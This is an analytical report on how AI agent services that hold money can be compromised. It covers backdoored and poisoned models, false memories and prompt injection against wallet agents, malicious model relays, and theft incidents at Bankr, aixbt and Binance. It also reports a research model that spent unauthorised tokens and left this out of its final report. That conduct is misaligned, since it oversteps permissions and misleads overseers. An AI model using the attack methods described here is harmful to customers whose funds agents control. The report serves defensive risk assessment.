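Suppose an agent service gives all its agents the same market news, and its model has a backdoor that a certain phrase activates. If an attacker gets the phrase into a headline, every agent that reads it receives the trigger at about the same time, without any agent having to infect another. Each can then act through its own user's account with valid authority. Matsuoka likewise argues that one broadcast is enough to activate a hidden fault shared by a fleet of agents. The trigger phrase need not contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injection may miss it.

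The trigger can be a combination of ordinary words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports backdoors of this kind that leaked user data through the agent's tools, in three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The backdoors activated on more than 94% of prompts containing the trigger. A tester who didn't know the words would be very unlikely to find them, because 10,000 common words form about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion sets of three.

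Huang and colleagues used the user's location, internet address, language and degree of formality as triggers, rather than particular words. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), other researchers have spread a trigger over several parts of a conversation, or made fine-tuning itself the trigger. A downloaded model with a fine-tuning trigger would behave normally until the developer fine-tuned it for its job, so tests before then would not reveal the poisoning.

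Tests of general ability don't reveal the poisoning either. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Matsuoka adds that a model may behave differently once an operator connects it to particular tools and data, so testing it in a chat window is a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent.

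A large service may discover a backdoor that a tester missed, because it handles so many requests that some may activate the backdoor by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, triggers of two or more words went off by mistake on up to 0.3% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 requests a day would see up to 300 unexplained actions a day, and if these were payments, customers would soon complain. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden until the chosen day would need a trigger that goes off by accident less often. Hu and colleagues measured accidental activation rates of at most 0.06%, which would still mean up to 60 a day, but they saw none on one of their test sets.

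### Removing a backdoor

The best-known early work on removing harmful behaviour planted in a model is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to behave helpfully under evaluation but harmfully in certain circumstances, such as when a particular year appeared in the model's instructions. The team then tried to remove the harmful behaviour with standard safety training methods. Huang and colleagues recount that the behaviour could survive all of them, and that training on deliberately difficult prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better.

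In most later experiments on agents, ordinary further training did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took models that had been poisoned with a quarter or half of their training records malicious, and trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on a less heavily poisoned model. Its success on shop tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. They explain that the reward did not discourage the backdoor, since the model could complete the task and still leak the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on clean data hardly reduced the success rate of BadAgent, one of the first backdoors in an agent.

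However, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor they had planted to make a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued pre-training on clean text. The rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why.

Huang and colleagues had more success with a method that targets backdoors directly. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When an attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them, though the full procedure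 still removed most. A defender who cannot test for the original trigger has no direct way to know whether the method worked.

These backdoors may have been unusually easy to deal with. The researchers trained the model to write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting, so that they could separately measure whether it recognised the trigger and whether it took the harmful action, but a thief would leave the phrase out. They tested only one model, and they still found traces of the trigger inside it after its behaviour had returned to normal.

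### How well detection works

A developer can check the data for poison before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety filters on their poisoned records, and none found more than 8% of the malicious actions when the attacker had written the records directly. The filter that found the most on the shop data also flagged 52% of clean examples, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer service records normally contain. Financial records would presumably cause the same false alarms. One filter caught 69% of the web records that contained injected instructions, with no false alarms, but the records it missed would still have been enough to plant a working backdoor.

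Another approach is to examine the model itself before deployment. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its method detected every backdoor the researchers planted, but it also wrongly flagged two of six clean models made with different training settings. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught the backdoored models. Six is a small sample. A method that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of six. For one family of models, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

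Small test sets are common in this field. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on 10 poisoned and 10 clean language models of each type, or 5 of each in another set. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) began with three poisoned and five clean models, and its scanner marked clean models as suspicious. A harmless tutorial on encoding text also set off a false alarm during development. The researchers warn that fixing one cause of false alarms doesn't guarantee that the scanner will still find unknown backdoors.

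A scanner can also come close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a specially marked form of the word "deployment". The method produced phrases about deployment, which would give an investigator a useful clue, but none of them activated the backdoor. An operator who only tried these phrases might conclude that the model was safe.

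The last chance to detect a backdoor is while the model is running. Many services already use a small draft model to speed up the main model by guessing its next words. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors how often those guesses are wrong, which increases when a backdoor activates. In tests where the backdoors almost always activated, the method missed at most 0.3% of prompts containing a trigger. It works poorly if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could easily happen if both models come from the same compromised source. Most of its false alarms came from short answers, so it may wrongly flag legitimate payment instructions, which are often short.

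*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) claims 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for its detector, so every error was a missed backdoor. The paper calls the system ready for production but leaves tests on a range of models and on more than 1,000 responses to future work. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector whose baseline for normal behaviour came from the wrong data. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of clean airline customer service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks.

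False alarms are more disruptive during operation than before deployment. An operator who scans a new model once a month has time to investigate a false alarm. In a service that handles 100,000 legitimate requests a day, a detector that checks every request and wrongly flags 1% of them would interrupt 1,000 a day, and the operator would be under pressure to switch it off.

### From a poisoned model to a stolen balance

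Most of these backdoors leaked data or ran commands. The survey by Mao and colleagues includes only one work, by Hirano and colleagues, that directly supports the route from a poisoned model to an unauthorised payment, and three others that support it indirectly. The survey describes the attack as a backdoor that defeats the check on spending. That could happen if the model itself decides whether a payment is within the rules, but a policy engine outside the model would still apply its own limits.

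The experiments by Huang and colleagues come closer to theft, because one of the harmful actions they planted was a money transfer in a simulated bank. They report that their backdoors almost always worked when the trigger was present and never worked without it. In one case, the agent transferred the money when its instructions said the user was connecting from a certain range of internet addresses. The instructions also told it to complete every task without asking the user to confirm. The experiment shows that a poisoned agent can make an unauthorised payment if nothing outside the model checks the payment. Huang and colleagues leave tests with outside protections to future work.

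An outside check would need to look at more than the format of a payment request. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors that produce correctly formed tool calls, the structured requests through which an agent acts. A signer that checked only the format would accept these calls, but a rule about the amount or recipient might block them. If the model had learned a fixed recipient during training, the operator could block that address after the first theft, but that would be too late if all the accounts paid at once. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and did not show that a backdoor that adapts to circumstances would last equally well.

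None of these experiments gave one poisoned model control of many accounts. Matsuoka searched public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a case in which a hidden fault spread through a fleet of agents, a trigger activated it and the agents then caused widespread damage. He found incidents that matched parts of this sequence but no documented case of the whole. His main example involves deleted files and backups, not stolen money. He also cautions that demonstrating each step separately does not demonstrate the whole attack. For an agent service, Hu and colleagues have shown that poisoned web text can produce a harmful agent, and Huang and colleagues have shown that a poisoned agent can send money, but the two studies used different models and planted the backdoors in different ways.

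## Experiments and measurements on compromising running agents

An attacker who cannot interfere with a model's training can still attack a running agent through the text it reads, the memories it stores or the services that carry its messages. In most experiments, the attacker takes over one agent at a time. For a service with many accounts, the damage depends on whether the attacker must repeat the attack for each account or can reach all of them at once.

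### False memories in agents that hold wallets

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots together managed over $25 million. They gave an agent an account on the social network X and access to a crypto wallet. When they posted a reply asking it to send them 0.001 ether, it did so, first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS kept the private key away from the model, but the model could still order a payment.

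The researchers stopped this attack by putting markers around any text from X and telling the model to treat it as data. The defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS showed the model the agent's past transactions along with each new request, so the attacker's request looked normal beside a similar one that had just gone through.

Patlan and colleagues then planted a false memory by sending the agent a message on the chat platform Discord. The message contained an invented conversation, formatted like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent retrieved the invented conversation and sent the money to the attacker's address. In another experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction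 directly into an agent's database, which also redirected a transfer. Both transfers took place on test networks.

The Discord attack reached beyond the attacker's own conversation, since it changed what happened to requests on a different platform. But the agent paid from a single wallet, so the experiment didn't show that one false memory could drain many customers' wallets.

To measure how often such attacks work, the team built CrAIBench, a benchmark with over 150 tasks, such as transfers, trades and votes, and over 500 attacks. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, using the same core wording for prompt injection and memory injection. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four. Memory injection still worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model. The researchers attribute this to models relying more on their own history than on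 text from outside.

The benchmark put each false record directly into the model's context. A real attacker would first have to get the agent to store the record and retrieve it at the right moment, so the 55.1% success rate applies only once both have happened. All four models are also well behind those that services can use now.

Adding warnings to the system prompt, or telling the agent to ask for confirmation before paying, greatly reduced prompt injection but did much less against false memories. Fine-tuning worked better. Patlan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained false memories. Successful attacks fell from 103 out of 121 to 2, and the model still completed 87.1% of its tasks when not under attack. The experiment used single-step tasks and a fixed set of attacks, so the result may not hold for longer tasks or against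 an attacker who studies the trained model.

### When a planted memory reaches other users

For a false memory to spread from one user to another, the agent has to save the attacker's text in a store that other users' sessions can read, retrieve it in one of those sessions, and act on it with access to that user's account. ElizaOS made this easy because it kept the history of all users, sessions and apps in one database.

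If each user has a separate store, and the database blocks one user's session from reading another user's store, the attacker can corrupt only their own records. The database has to enforce this rule because, if the model is only instructed to ignore other people's records, an attacker could get it to disobey.

Keeping each user's memory in a separate store does not protect users if an attacker can get the same text to all of their agents. An attacker might send a worthless token with a misleading description to thousands of wallets, and each agent might then save the description in its user's memory. A news feed that all the agents read could spread false text in the same way.

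Agents may also share data outside their memories. Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that a database entry, a file in shared storage or a queue of scheduled jobs can carry information from one session to the next, often with no record of where it came from. Suppose an operator separates all conversation histories but lets every agent add to one list of trusted payment addresses. An attacker who gets an address onto that list could still affect every customer.

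An attack spread over several sessions is also harder to detect. Azarafrooz built a set of test cases in which each message looks harmless and only the combination is an attack. One detector judged each session separately, and another read the full log of all sessions. Their detection rates were only about half what they were on an easier set of attacks. A detector that kept just the 50 most suspicious fragments did better than either. Each set had only 54 cases, and all the detectors used models from one family.

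Reading the full log exposes the detector to prompt injection. Azarafrooz describes messages from different sessions that look harmless separately but form an injected instruction to the detector when joined. If one detector monitors all of a service's accounts, an attacker who corrupts it can hide thefts from any of them.

### How often prompt injection works on 2026 models

Developers publish some of their security tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported how its own and rival models withstood a set of attacks from a red-teaming competition, where people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it.

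| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

In Anthropic's tests of its own and competitors' models, a single attempt worked 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time on Sol. Sol was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models in those tests, but OpenAI's own tests put the three in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The results depend heavily on which attacks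 the testers choose, so a service would be unwise to pick its model from one company's results.

Public competitions give broadly similar figures. In one, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models while hiding the attack from the user, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

How easily an agent is compromised can depend more on the kind of work it does than on its model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to compromise it in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards only reduced the 200-attempt success rate to 57.1%.

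Newer safeguards have done better in tests. Anthropic had professional attackers try to hijack Opus 5 as it used a web browser, and 3.7% of their attempts succeeded without added safeguards. None succeeded when the company turned on its strongest protection, which scans incoming text for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions.

There is much less published evidence about agents that handle money. VentureBeat found in a spring 2026 comparison that Anthropic had published injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, OpenAI had published them for connections to outside services, and Google had published none. None of these categories is specific to trading or payments.

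### Repeated attacks and one shared compromise

Suppose an attacker uses software to send a different injected message to each of the 100,000 accounts in the earlier example, which hold $2,000 each. If 0.2% of the messages work, as in the single-attempt test of Opus 5, the attacker takes over about 200 accounts and can steal up to $400,000. If the attacker tries each account up to 15 times, the success rate rises to 2.0%, and the attacker takes over about 2,000 accounts holding $4 million. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker would take over about 20,000 accounts holding $40 million.

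These calculations describe repeated attacks, where each account is a new target. But the accounts in one service share a model and a system prompt, and their agents often read the same material. The same text will therefore probably have the same result on many customers' agents, whether it hijacks them or fails.

Published tests show that successes cluster in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that the model was easy to hijack in some situations and very hard to hijack in others.

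The clustering is stronger in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards. The attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and about 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. All of the successes fell in 11 scenarios, where on average 43% of attempts worked. If the successes had been independent, they would have appeared in about 40 scenarios.

Suppose an attacker puts one text where all 100,000 agents will read it, and that the accounts behave like repeated attempts in a single scenario. The attacker has about a 9% chance of hijacking some 43,000 accounts, which hold $86 million, and a 91% chance of hijacking almost none. The average is 3,700 hijacked accounts, the same as for separate attacks that each have a 3.7% chance of success, but the standard deviation rises from about 60 accounts to about 12,000. The correlation between accounts is roughly 0.4. In the earlier calculation,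 a correlation of just 0.01 multiplied the standard deviation by about 30.

This calculation leaves out the safeguards that stopped every attack in the same test. Those safeguards could still have gaps, since zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

An attacker can also open an account with a public agent service, try out texts on their own agent until one works, and only then publish it where other customers' agents will read it. Since one working text is enough, a low average success rate may only mean a longer search. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers don't know the system and risk discovery each time they try. But an attacker who is also a customer can learn a good deal about the system, though the operator might notice the failed attempts.

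After 6,000 attempts to hijack one AI assistant all failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed. The 6,000 failures suggest a success rate below about 0.05% for attacks of the same kind, but they don't show how often a new kind of attack would succeed.

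### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

An injected instruction can also tell an agent to repeat it in messages to other agents, as Lee and Tiwari showed in their 2024 "Prompt Infection" experiments. The next agent may trust a message from another agent more than text from a web page, so it follows the instruction and passes it on.

The attack keeps spreading if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. If an agent writes to m others and each message works with probability s, then m × s must be greater than 1. At a success rate of 0.2%, each agent would have to write to more than 500 others, and at 3.1% to more than 32. But a text that has already hijacked one copy of a model is more likely than average to hijack the next copy. At the 43% success rate found in the vulnerable browser scenarios, writing to three others would be enough.

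*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models on several attacks, including some in which one agent exploited another's trust. In those, the user behaved normally. The aim was to take control of the computer running the agent, and no money was at stake. Such a test can show whether one agent will obey another, but not how far an instruction would spread through a network of thousands of agents.

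Many agent services do not need customers' agents to talk to each other, and this route is mostly closed when they don't. Patlan and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could still reach others by overwriting a memory they share. Agents that hire and pay one another are more exposed because they have to read messages from strangers. Even there, an attacker might do better by planting text in a news feed that every agent reads, since one successful text would reach them all without having to copy itself.

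### Services that relay calls to the model

A relay is one of the gateways mentioned earlier, through which many agents call their models. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a relay forwards its customers' requests through its own accounts with the model providers. Encryption protects the connection on either side, but the relay sees everything in plain text. A dishonest relay could change the recipient of a payment in the model's answer, and the agent would make the altered payment. The attacker wouldn't need to deceive the model, and could do the same to every customer of the relay.

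In April 2026, *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of 428 relays, 28 bought from online sellers and 400 free ones collected from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), the researchers opened an account with each relay, ran a coding agent through it in a sealed environment and executed every command that came back. They also gave the relays access to planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to a crypto wallet, then watched for anyone using them.

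| What the relay did | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into answers | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine relays that inserted code were designed to avoid discovery. One inserted nothing during the first 50 requests. The other inserted code only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and was working in one of two programming languages. A customer who tried either relay briefly before signing up would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

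Later accounts have misreported these numbers. Shou wrote on X that 26 relays were "secretly injecting malicious tool calls and stealing creds". That total adds the nine that inserted code to the 17 that used planted credentials, so not all 26 inserted code. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* gives 28, apparently because it counted the two evasive relays twice. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives a count of 18 relays that abused credentials, which probably includes the one that emptied the wallet.

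The reported $500,000 loss may have happened, but it isn't a finding of the study. It comes from the same post, which MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reproduces. Shou wrote that a relay had drained that amount from a client's wallet, but he didn't name the client or the relay, or give a record of the transaction. The paper's abstract mentions only the researchers' own wallet, and Crosley says the appendix puts the loss from that wallet at less than $50.

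The researchers tested each relay from their own account, so they could not see what it did to other customers. Two other experiments give a better idea of how many people one compromised relay could affect. In one, the team deliberately leaked a key to an OpenAI account, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. In the other, they set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon flowed through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens from 440 sessions of the coding assistant Codex and exposed 99 credentials.

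In 401 of the 440 sessions, the assistant was already running commands without asking. According to Crosley, the sessions covered 398 projects or machines, and the researchers could have altered the commands in any of them. They did not try to, and they kept only summary data. The experiment shows that whoever controls a few relays may be able to attack hundreds of users at once, although the users here were programmers, not people with trading accounts.

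A dishonest relay in an agent service could copy any private key or powerful credential in the messages and use it to steal the assets directly. If the relay could only alter payment requests, the signer's rules would still apply.

Honest relays can be compromised too. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for running a relay, in March 2026, and that these versions collected credentials and wallets. The paper also describes tests of 400 malicious insertions on four coding agents, in which the attacks were particularly effective when the agents had the most freedom to act alone.

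*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays and confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 answers. This result is more reassuring than the earlier study's but doesn't conflict with it. If 2.1% of relays inserted code, as in the earlier study, a random sample of 20 would include no such relay about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also excluded relays that required cryptocurrency payment or had no English interface, while most of the earlier sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities. They sent harmless, separate requests, which would not have triggered a relay that inserts code only when an agent acts without approval. They warn against combining their rates with those of the earlier study.

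The researchers did find that four relays returned requests to use tools after tools had been switched off. Answers from nine relays differed measurably from those of the official model, possibly because the relays had changed the settings or instructions, or used a cheaper model. Service operators who chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection might therefore be running a weaker one without knowing it.

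Model providers could prevent tampering by attaching a digital signature to each answer for the agent to check before acting. Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforces such a check. A signature also wouldn't stop a relay from reading a key that an agent sent through it.

Attackers could also compromise agents through the ready-made skills those agents install. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration that one malicious entry in a shared collection can reach every agent that installs new skills automatically. Standard checks confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, so they would not catch a skill that was harmful from the start.

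### From success rates to losses

If N accounts are at risk, the expected loss from one attack is N × e × s × d, where e is the share of agents that read the attacker's text, s is the chance that the text hijacks an agent that reads it, and d is the average loss per hijacked account. Laboratory tests measure s, and the other quantities depend on the service.

The total loss depends on how many agents read the malicious text, how often it works, and whether payments are limited. Suppose 5% of 100,000 agents read a text that works on 0.2% of them, and a spending limit caps each loss at $100. The attacker hijacks 10 accounts and steals $1,000. If all the agents read a text that works 43% of the time, and each of the 43,000 hijacked accounts loses $2,000 because payments have no limit, the total is $86 million. Both success rates come from Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.

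Tests usually leave out e, the chance that the agent reads the attack, by making sure that it does. Anthropic selected browser scenarios in which the agent would read the attack, and CrAIBench puts the false memory straight into the prompt. In real use, an agent might never open the page or retrieve the record, so a rate measured this way overstates the danger from any one attempt.

The tests also understate the risk in other ways. Developers can train a model against known attacks, and Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of them may give a false sense of security. A thief who hopes to steal millions can also spend far longer attacking one service than a tester spends on one scenario.

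The tests provide very little evidence about d. Most of them end, and count a success, once the agent takes a forbidden action. A real thief would continue until the money ran out, a limit applied or the operator shut the service down. The amount stolen would depend on how quickly the operator noticed, and only actual thefts, such as those from Bankr's users, provide any evidence of how quickly that happens.

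## Incidents in which one failure emptied many accounts

Thieves stole from wallets at Bankr, a crypto-trading agent, twice in May 2026. Bankr's customers can trade by posting a request in plain English on X and tagging the bot's account. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. The first theft took about $200,000 from a single wallet. The second, about two weeks later, affected 14 wallets, and people still disagree about how it happened.

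### A payment order in Morse code

The first wallet belonged to the X account of Grok, a chatbot made by the AI company xAI that replies in public to users who tag it. According to The Insider, a Russian news site retelling a report by CryptoSlate, the thief noticed that Grok's wallet held a membership token for the "Bankr Club", which gave the wallet wider rights to make transfers. The thief then posted a message in Morse code, and Grok publicly posted the decoded text, which told Bankr's bot to transfer tokens. The bot treated Grok's post as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent the thief 3 billion DRB, a token on the Base blockchain.

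This was a prompt injection that passed through two models run by two companies. Bankr could not control what Grok wrote, yet it accepted a post by Grok as proof that the wallet's owner wanted to pay. This was a mistake because any stranger could get Grok to repeat a decoded message. Bankr applied the same rule to other wallets, where it did little harm because human owners don't usually publish payment orders that strangers send them. Other automated accounts that repeat their users' text may have been just as exposed.

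An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies in order to prevent this kind of attack, but according to The Insider, the developers did not carry the block over into the newest version. That update apparently removed the protection from every account. Bankr could probably have found the gap by trying the old attack on the new version before releasing it.

After the theft, Bankr again blocked commands from Grok's replies. It also urged people who run agent wallets to turn on optional protections, such as accepting commands only from approved internet addresses and ignoring commands sent as replies on X. Grok's wallet probably had none of these protections, since Bankr had created it automatically and Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said no staff at Bankr or xAI controlled it.

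0xDeployer reported that 80% of the money, roughly $160,000, had come back. DRB holders were to discuss the rest, which they might let the thief keep as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

### Fourteen wallets and a disputed cause

On 19 May, Bankr announced on X that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to reimburse every loss. Bitcoinist (2026) reproduces the announcement, which did not include the cause or the total loss.

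Press reports soon blamed Grok again, based on a post by Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist. The post, which appears in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026), credits the explanation to a reply from Bankr's own bot. The reply attributed the attack to "a social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents", meaning Grok and Bankr's bot. Yu added that the attack seemed to be aimed at the two bots. Bitcoinist then presented the explanation as Yu's own conclusion, and The Merkle added the detail about Morse code, which probably belongs to the first theft.

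The bot's reply is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of a theft without having seen any security logs. The first theft had been in the news only two weeks earlier, so a model asked about stolen wallets could easily have repeated that story.

The explanation also fits badly with how Bankr works. An order posted by Grok's account moves money from Grok's wallet. To rob 14 other wallets this way, the attacker would have needed another flaw that let Grok's account place orders for them. Bankr had also just blocked Grok's replies, so that block would have had to fail within two weeks.

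Some of the other evidence points to stolen keys or credentials. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost his ether but kept his memecoins (tokens based on jokes). He saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private key another way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a new recovery phrase on a clean device, and check their computers for malware. This advice makes sense if a thief may have the old key, but a new key would not stop a bot from following a bad order. A security officer at Halborn, another blockchain security firm, pointed to possible faults in custody or in session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in.

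A thief who had broken into the place where Bankr stores all its keys would probably have robbed more than 14 customers, unless the shutdown came very quickly. A few stolen session tokens or infected computers would better explain the small number. Bankr doesn't appear to have published a post-mortem that would settle the question.

The cause matters for judging agent services. If the bot's explanation is correct, this would be the first known case of a prompt injection draining many customers' accounts at one service. If someone stole keys or session tokens, it was an ordinary crypto theft, and the company's use of AI was incidental.

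The reported losses range from $150,000 to $440,000, mostly because the figures measure different things. The $150,000 figure is the largest loss that any user reported from one wallet. The Merkle estimated that all 14 wallets together lost at least $170,000. The $440,000 figure is the amount Yu found in three addresses that he linked to the attacker. The total is probably between $170,000 and $440,000, although the three addresses may also contain money from other thefts, and the attacker may have moved some of Bankr's money elsewhere. The losses may have been very uneven. If one wallet lost $150,000 and the total was $170,000, the other 13 lost about $1,500 each on average.

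### A bot that changed its story

An earlier theft gives another reason to distrust a bot's explanation. In March 2025, the trading agent aixbt lost 55.5 ether in the theft that Marino and Juels attribute to an injected command. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent's X account gave much the same explanation, writing that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon", but also put the loss at only 30 ether.

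A member of the aixbt team who goes by rxbt denied that anyone had tricked the agent. He wrote that an intruder had entered a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which caused the payment. The agent's account then dropped its claim that it had been baited and promised better security after moving to a new server.

The team had reason to prefer this version, since a flaw in a dashboard is easier to fix than a model that follows strangers' orders. But the team's version is more specific than the agent's and explains how the payment happened. If it is right, the attacker never had to deceive the model. Only one wallet lost money, but an intruder in a similar dashboard at a large agent service could queue payments from every customer's account.

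An agent can also spend other people's money when there is no attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which OpenAI had an internal research model update a crypto trading app and run it on a test version of Ethereum. The model had no tokens to pay the network's fees, so it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough test tokens and spent some of them without permission. The tokens had little real value, but the model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it 91 days later during an audit. Customers of an agent service would probably notice missing money sooner, at least if the amounts were large.

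### The Binance theft

No AI service is known to have lost anything near the $200 million in the earlier example. The best comparisons for losses on that scale are failures of shared components that contain no AI model.

The largest of these happened on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's biggest crypto exchange, by misusing the service that signs its transactions. As Engadget's *Binance hacked for an estimated $6.3 billion in record crypto theft* (2026) recounts, the New York Times reported the theft and Binance confirmed the estimate on its website. The company published an incident report on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes the report at length, and it describes an attack that took months to prepare:

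- In June, an engineer who worked on wallet systems was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for managing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
- In September, attackers posing as recruiters interviewed another engineer by video and persuaded him to download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.
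- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two more engineers, including the one they had targeted in June. His computer held a credential for installing new software on Binance's systems.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to install and run their own software, which gave them access to the signing service.

The internal AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to others, but the losses came from the signing service.

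Binance found no evidence that the private keys had leaked, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). The thieves did not need the keys, because they could get Binance's own signer to produce valid signatures. They used the signer to give a smart contract under their control permission to act for one of Binance's wallets. An Ethereum feature called EIP-7702 lets an account grant this permission without revealing its key.

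That permission made the theft much harder to stop because it was recorded on the blockchain and did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system. Binance suspended withdrawals, but it also had to remove the permission from the wallet itself. According to Mediafax's *Binance explică cum s-a produs atacul cibernetic „extrem de sofisticat* (2026), five wallets sent millions of XRP, another cryptocurrency, to the attackers between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, and the last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56.

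The same thing could happen to an agent service. Shutting down a corrupted agent stops the losses only if each new payment needs a new signature. If an injected instruction led an agent to approve a lasting permission, a thief could keep taking money after the operator shut the agent down.

The thieves took the money from Binance's operational wallets, and customers' balances on the exchange did not change. An exchange pools much of its customers' money and records in its own database how much it owes each customer. A thief can therefore take many customers' money without touching their individual accounts. One transaction in the Binance theft moved about 167,464 ether, worth $388 million, and 63 other tokens.

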